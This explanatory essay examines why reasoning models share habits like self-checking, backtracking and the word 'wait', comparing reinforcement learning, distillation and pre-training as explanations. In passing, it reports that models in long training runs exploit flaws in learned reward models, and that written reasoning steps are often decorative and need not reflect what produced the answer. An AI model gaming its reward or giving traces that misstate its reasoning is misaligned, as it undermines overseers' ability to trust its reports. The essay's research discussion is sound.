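# Why reasoning models' traces look alike: independent emergence under reinforcement learning, or distillation

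## What reasoning traces look like, and three explanations for their likeness

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers followed within months. Models from different companies check their results, give up on failed attempts and interrupt themselves with "wait" or "hmm" in much the same way, and researchers disagree about where these habits came from. The answer matters in practice because, as *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out, some methods for estimating a model's uncertainty count words such as "wait" as signs of doubt, and a word that a model picked up by imitation may be poor evidence of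 doubt.

Here is a short invented trace. The problem is to find two numbers that add up to 17 and have a product of 60.

| Step | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The numbers are probably close together, so try 8 and 9. | First attempt |
| 2 | 8 × 9 = 72, but the product should be 60, so this pair fails. | Self-verification |
| 3 | Wait, trying pairs one at a time could take a while. Drop that and set up an equation. | Backtracking, with "Wait" as its marker |
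| 4 | Call one number x. The other is 17 − x, so x(17 − x) = 60, or x² − 17x + 60 = 0. | New approach |
| 5 | That factors into (x − 5)(x − 12) = 0. The numbers are 5 and 12. | Answer |

Self-verification means checking a result or step already on the page. Backtracking means abandoning a line of attack and returning to an earlier point. The two often appear side by side, as in steps 2 and 3. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a general-purpose reasoning model, counts the check alone as verification and the change of course after a failed check as backtracking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) uses similar categories, with the sample phrases "Let's verify this result by..." for verification and "This approach won't work because..." for backtracking. A marker is a word or phrase that often signals one of these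 behaviors, but the behavior doesn't depend on it. Step 3 would still contain a backtrack without the word "Wait".

Language models could write step-by-step working before o1, usually when a prompt asked for it. Reasoning models also return to earlier steps. *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), describes the older, short chain as a limited sequence of steps n₁, n₂, ..., nₖ in which each step leads only to the next and no step recurs. A long chain allows many more steps, lets several branches leave the same step, and permits returns, so that nᵢ = nⱼ for some i < j. The survey divides these returns into feedback, which evaluates what the model has written, and refinement, which changes it. Feedback is the same as self-verification. Refinement is slightly broader than backtracking, since it includes repairing a step on the spot.

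Real traces are longer and more repetitive than the invented one. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the traces of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found that the traces follow a regular pattern in which the model restates the problem, works out an interim answer, reconsiders it one or more times, and then commits to a final answer. One of their examples asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half as many of white. The trace reaches three, then checks the answer after "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here" and again after "hold on", confirming three both times. It then tries another approach, introduced by "Alternatively", before answering three. On a harder problem, about seating eight people at a round table, the trace reaches the correct figure of 720 early but then reconsiders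 about twenty times, producing 240 and 480 along the way.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large and varied body of text. Next comes mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase shorter than pre-training but longer than the final stages, with a higher share of specialised material such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists large-scale synthetic data (text written by models) among developers' uses for the phase, and notes that the field has no agreed definition of it. Synthetic data can include reasoning traces, so mid-training matters to this subject. The model that results from these two stages is the base model.

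In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to reproduce them token by token. If the examples are traces full of "wait", the training directly makes the model more likely to write "wait".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works from the model's own attempts. A program or a reference answer confirms whether each attempt reached the right result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common version of the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. On a mathematics problem an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Each attempt i then receives a score relative to its group:

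Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a "wait" inside a correct attempt becomes more likely whether or not it contributed to the answer.

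Many reasoning models go through all of these stages in this order. Zero-RL skips the fine-tuning on example traces and applies RLVR directly to a base model. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers reported an "aha moment" in training when the use of "wait" suddenly rose. Zero-RL is useful evidence because any habit in the finished model came from the base model, the reward, or the two together. Some developers instead briefly fine-tune the model on example traces before reinforcement learning, which they call a cold start.

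Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To distill reasoning, a developer gives the teacher a large set of problems, records its traces, and may discard those with wrong answers or unreadable text. The developer then uses the remaining traces for supervised fine-tuning of the student. This requires only the text of the traces, not access to the teacher's internal parameters. Because the fine-tuning covers every token of each trace, the student learns the teacher's phrasing as well as its method.

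### A run of similar models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to change approach when one fails. OpenAI published a few sample traces and otherwise showed users only a model-written summary. In November 2024 Qwen, Alibaba Cloud's model team, released a preview of QwQ, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called "clearly inspired" by o1. When he asked it to count the r's in "strawberry", its output included "Wait, but maybe I miscounted", followed by a letter-by-letter recount. In December Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which it described as trained to generate the "thinking process" in its response. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* both placed it in the same class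 as o1. DeepSeek-R1 followed early in 2025, with its traces open to everyone, and then Qwen3, whose reasoning Marjanović and colleagues found similar to R1's.

The traces are less alike than this list suggests. OpenAI released only a few examples of o1's raw traces, which it picked itself, so any claim about how o1 reasons rests on those examples and the company's description. Journalists who called a model "o1-style" mostly meant that it wrote at length before answering, not that its phrasing resembled o1's. Marjanović and colleagues also found a clear exception when they ran the same mathematics experiments on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI later released for anyone to download. Its reasoning pattern was very different from that of R1 and Qwen3. Strong reasoning models therefore do not all end up with the same style, and a good explanation has to allow for the exceptions.

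### Three explanations

Independent emergence is the view that reinforcement learning produced the habits separately at each developer. All models make mistakes, and attempts that catch more of them reach the right answer more often, so this kind of training reinforces checking wherever it is used. This plausibly explains the behaviour, but it explains the vocabulary less well, because a reward for correct answers is the same whether the model writes "wait", writes "let me recheck" or checks without announcing it. A defender can reply that English has few short ways of interrupting oneself and that any model trained on English will favour those few. That reply is reasonable, but it attributes part of the likeness to the training text.

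On the distillation view, one or a few models acquired the habits first, and the rest picked them up from those models' traces. This could happen deliberately, when developers fine-tune a model on a teacher's traces, or accidentally, since traces that people post online can end up in later models' training data. Either way, we would expect the models to share phrasing. But the first teacher must have acquired its habits some other way. Distillation also depends on access to traces, and while R1 prints its whole trace for anyone to collect, o1 never did.

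The shared inheritance explanation attributes the likeness to the text that all these models learned from. Every large collection of web pages includes some writing in which people work through a problem, check their sums and change their minds. Gandhi and colleagues counted how often verification and backtracking occur in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text for pre-training. Chen and colleagues report the related proposal that pre-training already embeds long reasoning in a model and that later training or a suitable prompt activates it. But an inheritance common to all models cannot fully explain the likeness, because base models differ a good deal. Gandhi and colleagues found habits such as verification and backtracking far more often in a small Qwen model than in a Llama model of the same size.

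More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and for many models some mixture is likely. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. Pre-training may therefore supply a habit at a low rate, which reinforcement learning may then multiply. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages, Kou and colleagues found that the word "wait" became common during mid-training and that the developers' zero-RL recipe then more than doubled its rate. A habit may also emerge under reinforcement learning in one developer's model and spread to other developers' models by distillation. Some mid-training mixtures contain another model's traces, and in those cases distillation and shared inheritance are the same process.

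In their pure forms the explanations still lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | Independent emergence | Distillation | Shared inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the marker | Checking increases and the marker appears, because the reward is enough | The marker stays absent, because no trace supplies it | The marker stays absent, because the base has nothing to amplify |
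| Exact wording across developers | Similar checking, in phrases that vary from one developer to another | The same phrases, including arbitrary quirks of one teacher | Phrases common in human problem-solving, closest between models with similar training text |
| Order of dates | No particular order; habits can arise before anyone publishes traces | The likeness follows the release of a teacher's traces | The habits are already present in base models older than o1 |
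| Models never trained on traces | They acquire the habits during reinforcement learning | They lack the habits | They show the habits before reinforcement learning, at least at a low rate |

Zero-RL on a base model without the marker is a strong test of independent emergence, but it cannot distinguish between the other two explanations, which predict the same result. Comparing dates can rule out a teacher whose traces appeared too late, but it can never prove copying. Shared wording is most informative when the phrase is unusual, because two models could easily arrive at an ordinary word like "wait" separately.

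The most direct evidence would come from models never trained on traces, but it is hard to be sure which models those are. Kou and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After zero-RL with the General-Reasoner recipe, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher. Reinforcement learning may have produced the marker almost from nothing, or the word may have been latent in the base model. Qwen's developers describe a pre-training stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data, but leave it unclear whether this included traces.

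### Checking and "wait" as separate quantities

The usual measure of a marker's frequency is the marker rate, the number of occurrences per 1,000 generated tokens. Kou and colleagues treat a marker as nearly absent if its rate is below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or roughly once every 300.

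The behaviour is harder to measure, because someone has to read the trace and judge what each step does. Researchers usually use another language model to do this, and the results can mislead. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with a panel of human experts on 60 sentences, drawn from OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL. The experts' labels put the share of sentences that revise earlier work at 1.3% before training and 15.9% after it. One model's labels roughly matched the experts', but the other's showed the share falling from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but it shows that a published trend in "reflection" may depend on the choice of judge.

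A model can check its work without using a marker word such as "wait". Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. Partway through training, the model commented on its failed tries, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the comments and wrote one combination after another until one came out right. Neither version used "wait", so counting that word would miss the checking in both. A judge that looks for worded evaluations would report less checking in the later version, though the model had only stopped describing it.

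The reverse case, "wait" without a check, is harder to judge. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. After zero-RL, it followed 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without. The word is therefore more likely after an error, but it also often appears when nothing is wrong. That alone does not make it empty, since a person may sensibly re-check a correct sum. Other work that Kou and colleagues review gives more reason to think such markers can be empty. It found that reflection after a model has reached an answer mostly confirms that answer, that many written steps are decorative, and that blocking marker words only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning.

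The wording of traces can also change without removing the checking. Before training R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. Both models verify and reflect. DeepSeek attributes the "vivid reasoning patterns" that users see in R1 primarily to its own engineering.

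## Why rewarding correct answers might favour checking and backtracking

If catching mistakes earns a model more reward, training should favour checking and backtracking even when developers have never seen each other's traces. This argument for independent emergence assumes that a single attempt at a problem often fails and that the model can detect at least some of its errors.

The checking need not be very good. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how good it has to be in a simplified setting where one wrong step ruins the answer. The model passes or rejects each step it writes and redoes the ones it rejects. Let e₋ be the share of right steps that it wrongly rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it lets through. With no limit on retries, checking raises accuracy exactly when

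e₋ + e₊ < 1

A checker can err by rejecting a right step or by passing a wrong one. If it approves steps at random, these two error rates add up to exactly 1, and any checker whose rates add up to less helps. Suppose half of a model's steps are right and both error rates are 20%. Of 100 steps, it passes 40 of the 50 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so 80% of the steps it keeps are right. If it retries each rejected step until one passes, its chance of a correct answer on a five-step problem rises from about 3% to about 33%.

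Going back more than one step helps only under stricter conditions. Yu and colleagues also considered a model that discards the previous step after m rejected tries at the current one. On long problems, this beats simple retrying only if the model rejects steps more often on a hopeless path than on a good one and m is large enough. In the example above, the model rejects half of its steps on a good path, so it would have to reject more than half on a hopeless one, and m would have to be at least 3.

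Yu and colleagues then trained very small transformers, of 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. They first taught the models to check by supervised training on labelled steps, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning could make the models check more often, but it did little to reduce their checking errors. A reward for correct answers may therefore affect how often a model checks more than how well it checks.

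How strongly training favours backtracking also depends on the task. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle that lists the links of two separate chains in any order, names a starting point, and asks for the end of the chain that contains it. A one-layer transformer can earn almost the full reward either by following the links straight to the end or by wandering back and forth, mostly backwards, until it happens to get there. They proved that training on final answers leads to the straight route if the training data has enough short examples. So when a direct method exists, this kind of training can settle on a solution with no backtracking. Separate training runs can converge on backtracking only if they use problems where the model can't avoid wrong turns.

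### Backtracking on a branching graph

Wei and Kim (2026) analysed a task of that sort in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*. W branches lead away from a fork, and each ends in a leaf. Each branch contains K "diamonds", which are pairs of points joined by L parallel edges, and a single edge connects each diamond to the next. One leaf is the target, but the model's moves do not depend on which one, so it has to enter branches and back out of dead ends until it reaches the target.

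The model is much simpler than a language model. Its next move depends only on the edge it has just crossed and the direction of travel. After pre-training, it is equally likely to make any available move, which makes it bad at retreating. When it has backed out across a diamond, L parallel edges lead back in and only one edge leads further out, so it keeps retreating with probability 1/(L + 1), or one in six when L is five.

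Wei and Kim compared three ways of training this model:

| Training | What the model learns | Expected steps to find the target |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on shortest paths | To keep going forward; retreating stays as it was | Grows as W × L^K |
| RLVR on its own runs | To keep going forward, and to keep retreating once it has turned back | Grows as W × K |
| SFT on traces of the RLVR-trained model | Efficient backtracking, copied from the traces | Grows as W × K |

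The shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them gets no practice in backing out of one, and its search time grows exponentially with the length of a branch. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and five edges per diamond, the search time of the RLVR-trained model settled at 900 steps. For the model trained on shortest paths, the exponential term alone would be 5^15, or about 30 billion, on the same graph.

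Training can weaken a model's tendency to backtrack before strengthening it. Early in training, a model heading back towards the fork may have reached a dead end or may have turned round at random. Midway along a branch, these two cases are hard to tell apart, so training can briefly weaken backtracking there. Once the model's forward moves are reliable, it nearly always heads back because it has reached a dead end, so training strengthens backtracking along the whole branch.

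The last row of the table matters most for the question of origins. Supervised fine-tuning fails when the training examples show only shortest paths, because they contain no backtracking, and succeeds when the examples include it. The theorems are therefore consistent with both independent emergence and distillation. A model that backtracks efficiently could have learned to do so from a reward or from another model's traces.

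Some of Wei and Kim's assumptions limit how far the result generalises. They assume the base model already retreats some of the time, so training only has to strengthen an existing move. Their reward also includes a penalty for length. A run stops only when it reaches the target, so every run eventually succeeds and runs differ only in how long they take. Without the penalty, the model would learn nothing from the reward. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to have the same effect, but they do not prove it.

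The exponential gap also depends on the model's lack of memory. If a separate program stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the search time after ordinary fine-tuning falls to the order of W × K × L, only L times longer than after RLVR. A language model can reread its own trace and see what it has tried, so the smaller gap probably describes real models better.

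### Reweighting what the model already writes

In all these results, training strengthens something the model could already do. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe this as amplifying "a minimal level of competence", and they prove that without enough short examples, even exponentially long training leaves their model almost where it started.

Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of its responses. Responses with a check are correct 60% of the time, and the rest 40% of the time. Now keep only the correct responses and train the model to produce responses in the proportions that remain. The new share of responses with a check is

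(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.40) = 0.006 / 0.402 ≈ 1.5%

In terms of odds, each round multiplies the odds of checking by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. If the success rates stay the same, the growth looks like this:

| Rounds | Share of responses with a check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 26 | 99.7% |

The share passes 99% at round 23. Someone who looked at the model only before and after training might well conclude that training had created the habit. If the habit started in one response in a million, it would take 46 rounds to pass 99%, only twice as many. But a habit that starts at zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by 1.5 gives zero.

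The fixed success rates are the strongest assumption here. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash* that when training reweights responses to one question by whether they are correct, it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. In the limit, only correct responses to that question remain, so there is nothing left to select and the share of responses with a check stops at 1.5%. The later rounds in the table therefore require new problems on which the model still often fails, and the habit of checking must carry over to them from the old ones.

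The calculation also assumes that the model writes enough responses for the shares to match their expected values, and that nothing else in training affects the habit. Real training adjusts the model in smaller steps, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting point, so the number of rounds does not translate into a number of training steps. By the same arithmetic, checks would also become more common if they did not cause the higher success rate but merely tended to appear in responses that would have been right anyway.

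"Zero" also needs a qualification. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so no response is strictly impossible. In practice, what matters is whether the habit appears during training. If it occurs in one response in a million and a training run samples 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears, in which case the reward cannot reinforce it. Its absence from a test is also weak evidence that the model never produces it. By Wu and colleagues' formula, if 8,192 responses contain no instance, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 2,700.

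Their experiments tested whether RLVR lets models solve questions that the starting model could not. They gave each model many attempts at every question, at least a thousand in most comparisons, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. After RLVR, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions it had not solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. It solved another 2,388 both before and after. All eight models they compared lost more questions than they gained.

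RLVR training made the model more reliable. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model gave the right answer 12% of the time on a single attempt, and an RLVR-trained model 96% of the time. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. On a few other tasks, the trained model kept an advantage even at the largest number of attempts tested, so the gains may not always be limited to reliability.

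This fits the reweighting explanation, but it is indirect evidence about checking because Wu and colleagues counted solved questions rather than instances of checking or backtracking. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had very likely learned R1's ways of checking before this round of reinforcement learning began.

Training could also produce a habit that the base model almost never shows in full. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the newly solved questions may come from combining skills that the starting model already had but rarely used together. Backtracking could arise the same way. A base model might sometimes remark that a result looks wrong, and sometimes begin a fresh attempt, but hardly ever do one right after the other. If the combination leads to more correct answers, reinforcement learning could make it common. It would then be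 reasonable to call backtracking new behaviour, even though each part came from the base model.

### Why the reward does not choose the word

This argument explains why training might favour checking and backtracking, but it does not easily explain the word "wait". Two base models might check their work equally often and equally well, but one begins 80% of its checks with "wait" and 20% with "hold on", while the other does the reverse. Because a correct response earns the same reward with either phrase, training would make both phrases more common without changing the balance between them. Both models would then check often but still differ in which phrase they use most.

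The phrase could still matter if it affected what came next. In human writing, "wait" often comes just before a correction, so a model trained on that writing may be more likely to look for an error after producing the word. Responses with "wait" would then succeed more often than responses with a weaker opening, and the reward would favour the word itself. I expect this happens to some extent, but the shared preference would come partly from the pre-training text, as shared inheritance predicts. The effect also seems small in trained models, since the work reviewed by Kou and colleagues found that blocking marker words reduces their accuracy only slightly.

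Chance may also make some phrases common. If a phrase happens to appear in more of the successful attempts early on, training makes it more frequent, and the effect can build on itself. But the phrases that become common by chance should differ between training runs, so chance is a better explanation for one model repeating a phrase than for many models sharing it.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to ensure that a trace affects the model's answer, or that it contains enough for a reader to verify that answer. One of its tests has a second model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. If outcome rewards don't ensure even these properties, they are unlikely to determine which interjection a model uses.

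### Backtracking without words

The models in the theoretical work above have no English vocabulary. Wei and Kim's model moves along edges, and the small transformers of Yu and colleagues mark their steps with ticks and crosses. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for backtracking in a language model that can work on a question without producing text. Their model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and repeatedly passes its internal state through the same block of layers before producing a word. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye used this to read off the model's top-ranked answer after each of 30 passes.

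They tested it on 260 questions with four possible answers, presenting each question with the answers in 25 orders. They counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three passes in a row, another later did the same, and the model finished on that later answer. When the wrong options were plausible, the model backtracked in 32% of instances. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, against 25% expected by chance. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model settles on "fish" before moving to "echinoderm".

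Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in instances with a backtrack, without saying whether the difference is relative or in percentage points. It is probably relative, judging by their other figures. The model moved to the correct answer in 52% of backtracks, and a backtrack by definition ends on the final answer, so about 52% of instances with a backtrack finished correctly. Accuracy in the remaining instances would then be about 39% if the difference is relative, but 18% if it is in percentage points, which is worse than guessing among four options.

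Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it backtracks. Their comparison can't establish that, since the model may backtrack more on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. To test the explanation, one would have to prevent the model from backtracking and see whether its accuracy fell.

The multiple-choice format also limits the finding. The result shows that a model's leading answer can change before the model writes a word, and that these changes follow a pattern. But the question supplies all the candidates, so the model does not have to come up with an alternative. A change of leading answer is also weaker than backtracking in a written trace, because the model's estimate may improve gradually without a separate step in which it detects an error.

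Earlier work on the same model gives some reason for caution. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn short sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and checked whether the intermediate result, 6, became prominent before the final answer, 7. Instead, both numbers rose quickly in the early passes, and the final answer ranked higher from the start. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, going from 4 to 32 passes raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, while the model reached 24.9% under the same strict scoring when it could write out its steps. Lu and colleagues do not rule out hidden step-by-step reasoning, and choosing among four given answers may require less of it than arithmetic does.

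The two studies are compatible if Huginn can revise a choice internally but can't carry out a long calculation that way. Cui and Ye's result would then support the claim that something like backtracking can occur without "wait" or any other marker. It does not show that rewarding correct answers produces this behaviour, because they describe no reinforcement learning on answers in Huginn's training.

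## Reinforcement learning without example traces: what appeared, and what the base model already wrote

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was a practical test of whether a reward for correct answers can produce checking and backtracking without example traces. DeepSeek reported that reflection grew throughout the run and that the word "wait", nearly absent at first, became much more frequent. But two months after R1's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the base model already reflected on its own work and sometimes wrote "wait" when it did. The growth during training is therefore weaker evidence for independent emergence than it would be if the base model had shown neither habit.

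### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that solutions written by people often omit reflection and verification, so a model trained to reproduce them may never learn these useful steps.

The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with the reasoning and the answer inside separate pairs of tags. It contained no guidance on how to reason, such as instructions to check a result or try a second approach.

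The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, in which a second model scores the output, because a model in a long training run tends to exploit their flaws. This also makes the run easier to interpret, because a learned reward model might have given higher scores to traces that sounded careful. A program that checks only the answer and the tags can't reward a trace just for containing "wait".

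Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run of 10,400 steps covered about 5.3 million attempts. A habit found in one of every 100,000 attempts would appear about 50 times in the run, so the reward could act on it. A penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move far from the base model in stages.

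On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. Checking can help most on the hardest problems because first attempts fail there most often, but the easier problems also had less room for improvement.

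The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

### What the word counts show

In DeepSeek's published example of the "aha moment", a partly trained version of the model works on an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, rearranges, and gets an equation in x⁴. It then writes "Wait" three times, followed by "an aha moment I can flag here", and returns to the original equation. The second attempt also starts by squaring both sides, so the model seems to be re-checking its work rather than trying a new method. The excerpt ends before the answer, so a reader can't tell whether the restart helped.

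DeepSeek also counted words that signal reflection over the whole run, using a list of ten merged from three experts' suggestions: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The combined count rose gradually, ending at five to seven times its starting level. "Wait", however, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

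The rise in the combined count may come almost entirely from longer responses. Liu and colleagues gave the base model and the finished R1-Zero the same 500 MATH problems. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965 and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. If DeepSeek counted words per response, this growth could explain the whole increase without the ten words becoming more frequent per 1,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not state whether its counts allow for length. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long piece of English.

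Longer responses alone can't explain the rise of "wait", because the word went from nearly absent to frequent, increasing faster than the text around it. A higher length limit may have contributed. The spikes came after step 8,000, and the limit doubled at step 8,200. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward, so the higher limit allowed very long attempts, with more room to reconsider, to succeed. DeepSeek does not connect the two events, and the model was already using "wait" occasionally before the change, so the higher limit could at most have sped up a rise that had already begun.

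R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace, which is further evidence that the reward leaves wording open. DeepSeek suggests this happened because most of the base model's training text was in those two languages. When it trained R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and it tested the effect of this reward on a smaller model. Without the reward, the smaller model's traces became steadily more mixed as training went on. Adding it kept the language consistent, left the mathematics score about the same and slightly lowered the coding score. Since a reward for correct answers did not determine which language the model reasoned in, it is unlikely to have determined which interjection the model used.

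### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Earlier work had found words of self-reflection in the base models behind open reproductions of R1-Zero, but nobody had tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek itself started from. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions, using the same style of prompt as R1-Zero.

They published three examples. On a trigonometry problem, the base model writes "Aha!" when it finds an identity it can use. On a word problem about a dog-walking business, it reaches a dead end, suggests looking for an error, and goes back to the problem's conditions. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking" and tries again. In this last example, the model backtracks and uses the usual marker, "Wait", before any reinforcement learning. The stage direction also resembles informal writing on the internet.

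To measure reflection, Liu and colleagues ran two detectors and counted a response only when both flagged it. One searched for 15 words and phrases, such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again". The other used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the whole response. Each produced false positives that the other could catch. The phrase search flagged a response that said to increase a number k and "check again", which was only a step in a procedure. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that tried 496, saw that it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492.

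With this method, Liu and colleagues found "a decent amount" of self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base's output and more in R1-Zero's. This rules out the strongest version of the emergence claim, that the reward created reflection from nothing, but training could still have increased it greatly.

Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses contained it, so their counts do not measure how common reflection was in individual responses. If reflection appeared in only 5% of responses and were equally likely on every question, about 34% of questions would count as showing it.

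They also left "wait" out of the phrase search because it produced too many false positives. Their examples show that the base model could write "wait" when it changed course, but not how often it did so. The search covered 40,000 responses, so an example picked from them may be very unusual. The examples are therefore consistent with DeepSeek's finding that the word was nearly absent early in training.

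Base models from different developers also preferred different phrases. Qwen2.5 models most often used phrases such as "check again", "double-check" and "re-evaluate". DeepSeek's models never used "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again", while Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pre-training text explain this.

If reinforcement learning only amplifies what the base model already does, reasoning models should keep some of these family preferences. If a finished model's phrasing matched another developer's model better than its own base model, that would suggest it had learned from the other model's traces. These counts can't settle where "wait" came from, though, because every family may have used that word from the start, and the phrase search would not have picked it up.

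### Whether reflection helped R1-Zero

A reward strengthens reflection most directly if responses that contain it are correct more often. Liu and colleagues tested whether this was true of the finished R1-Zero. They took the questions on which at least one of eight responses showed reflection, sampled 100 new responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

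This weakens the idea that R1-Zero reflects because reflection reliably leads to the right answer, but there are three reasons to be cautious. By the end of training, R1-Zero solved about 96% of problems on a standard MATH test, so on many questions both groups of responses were probably close to 100% accuracy. The model may also reflect more when an attempt is going badly, in which case equal accuracy could mean that reflection saved some attempts that would otherwise have failed. Finally, Liu and colleagues point out that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which a test of the finished model can't measure.

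A better test would be to have versions of R1-Zero from different stages of the training run continue the same unfinished attempts, with and without a reflective step. If reflection helped early and stopped helping later, that would support the reward-based explanation and also be consistent with this result.

### What DeepSeek-V3-Base had read

The base model's reflections must have come from its pre-training text. *DeepSeek-R1* states that this text consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It also says that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include OpenAI output in the final phase of pre-training, but the company has an obvious interest in showing that it did not copy a competitor on purpose.

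The disclosure raises the possibility that R1-Zero's habits were accidentally distilled from OpenAI's models. They are unlikely to have come from a reasoning model's traces, because DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI published only a few samples of o1's traces. Any OpenAI answers in the pre-training text would therefore have come from earlier chat models.

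DeepSeek notes that models such as GPT-4o usually give their solutions directly and rarely reflect or change approach. On a set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem, compared with 8,793 for R1. The leaked answers from such models could have taught the base model to set out its steps in order, but they probably contained few examples of giving up on a method. This argument depends on the July cutoff being accurate for all of the pre-training data.

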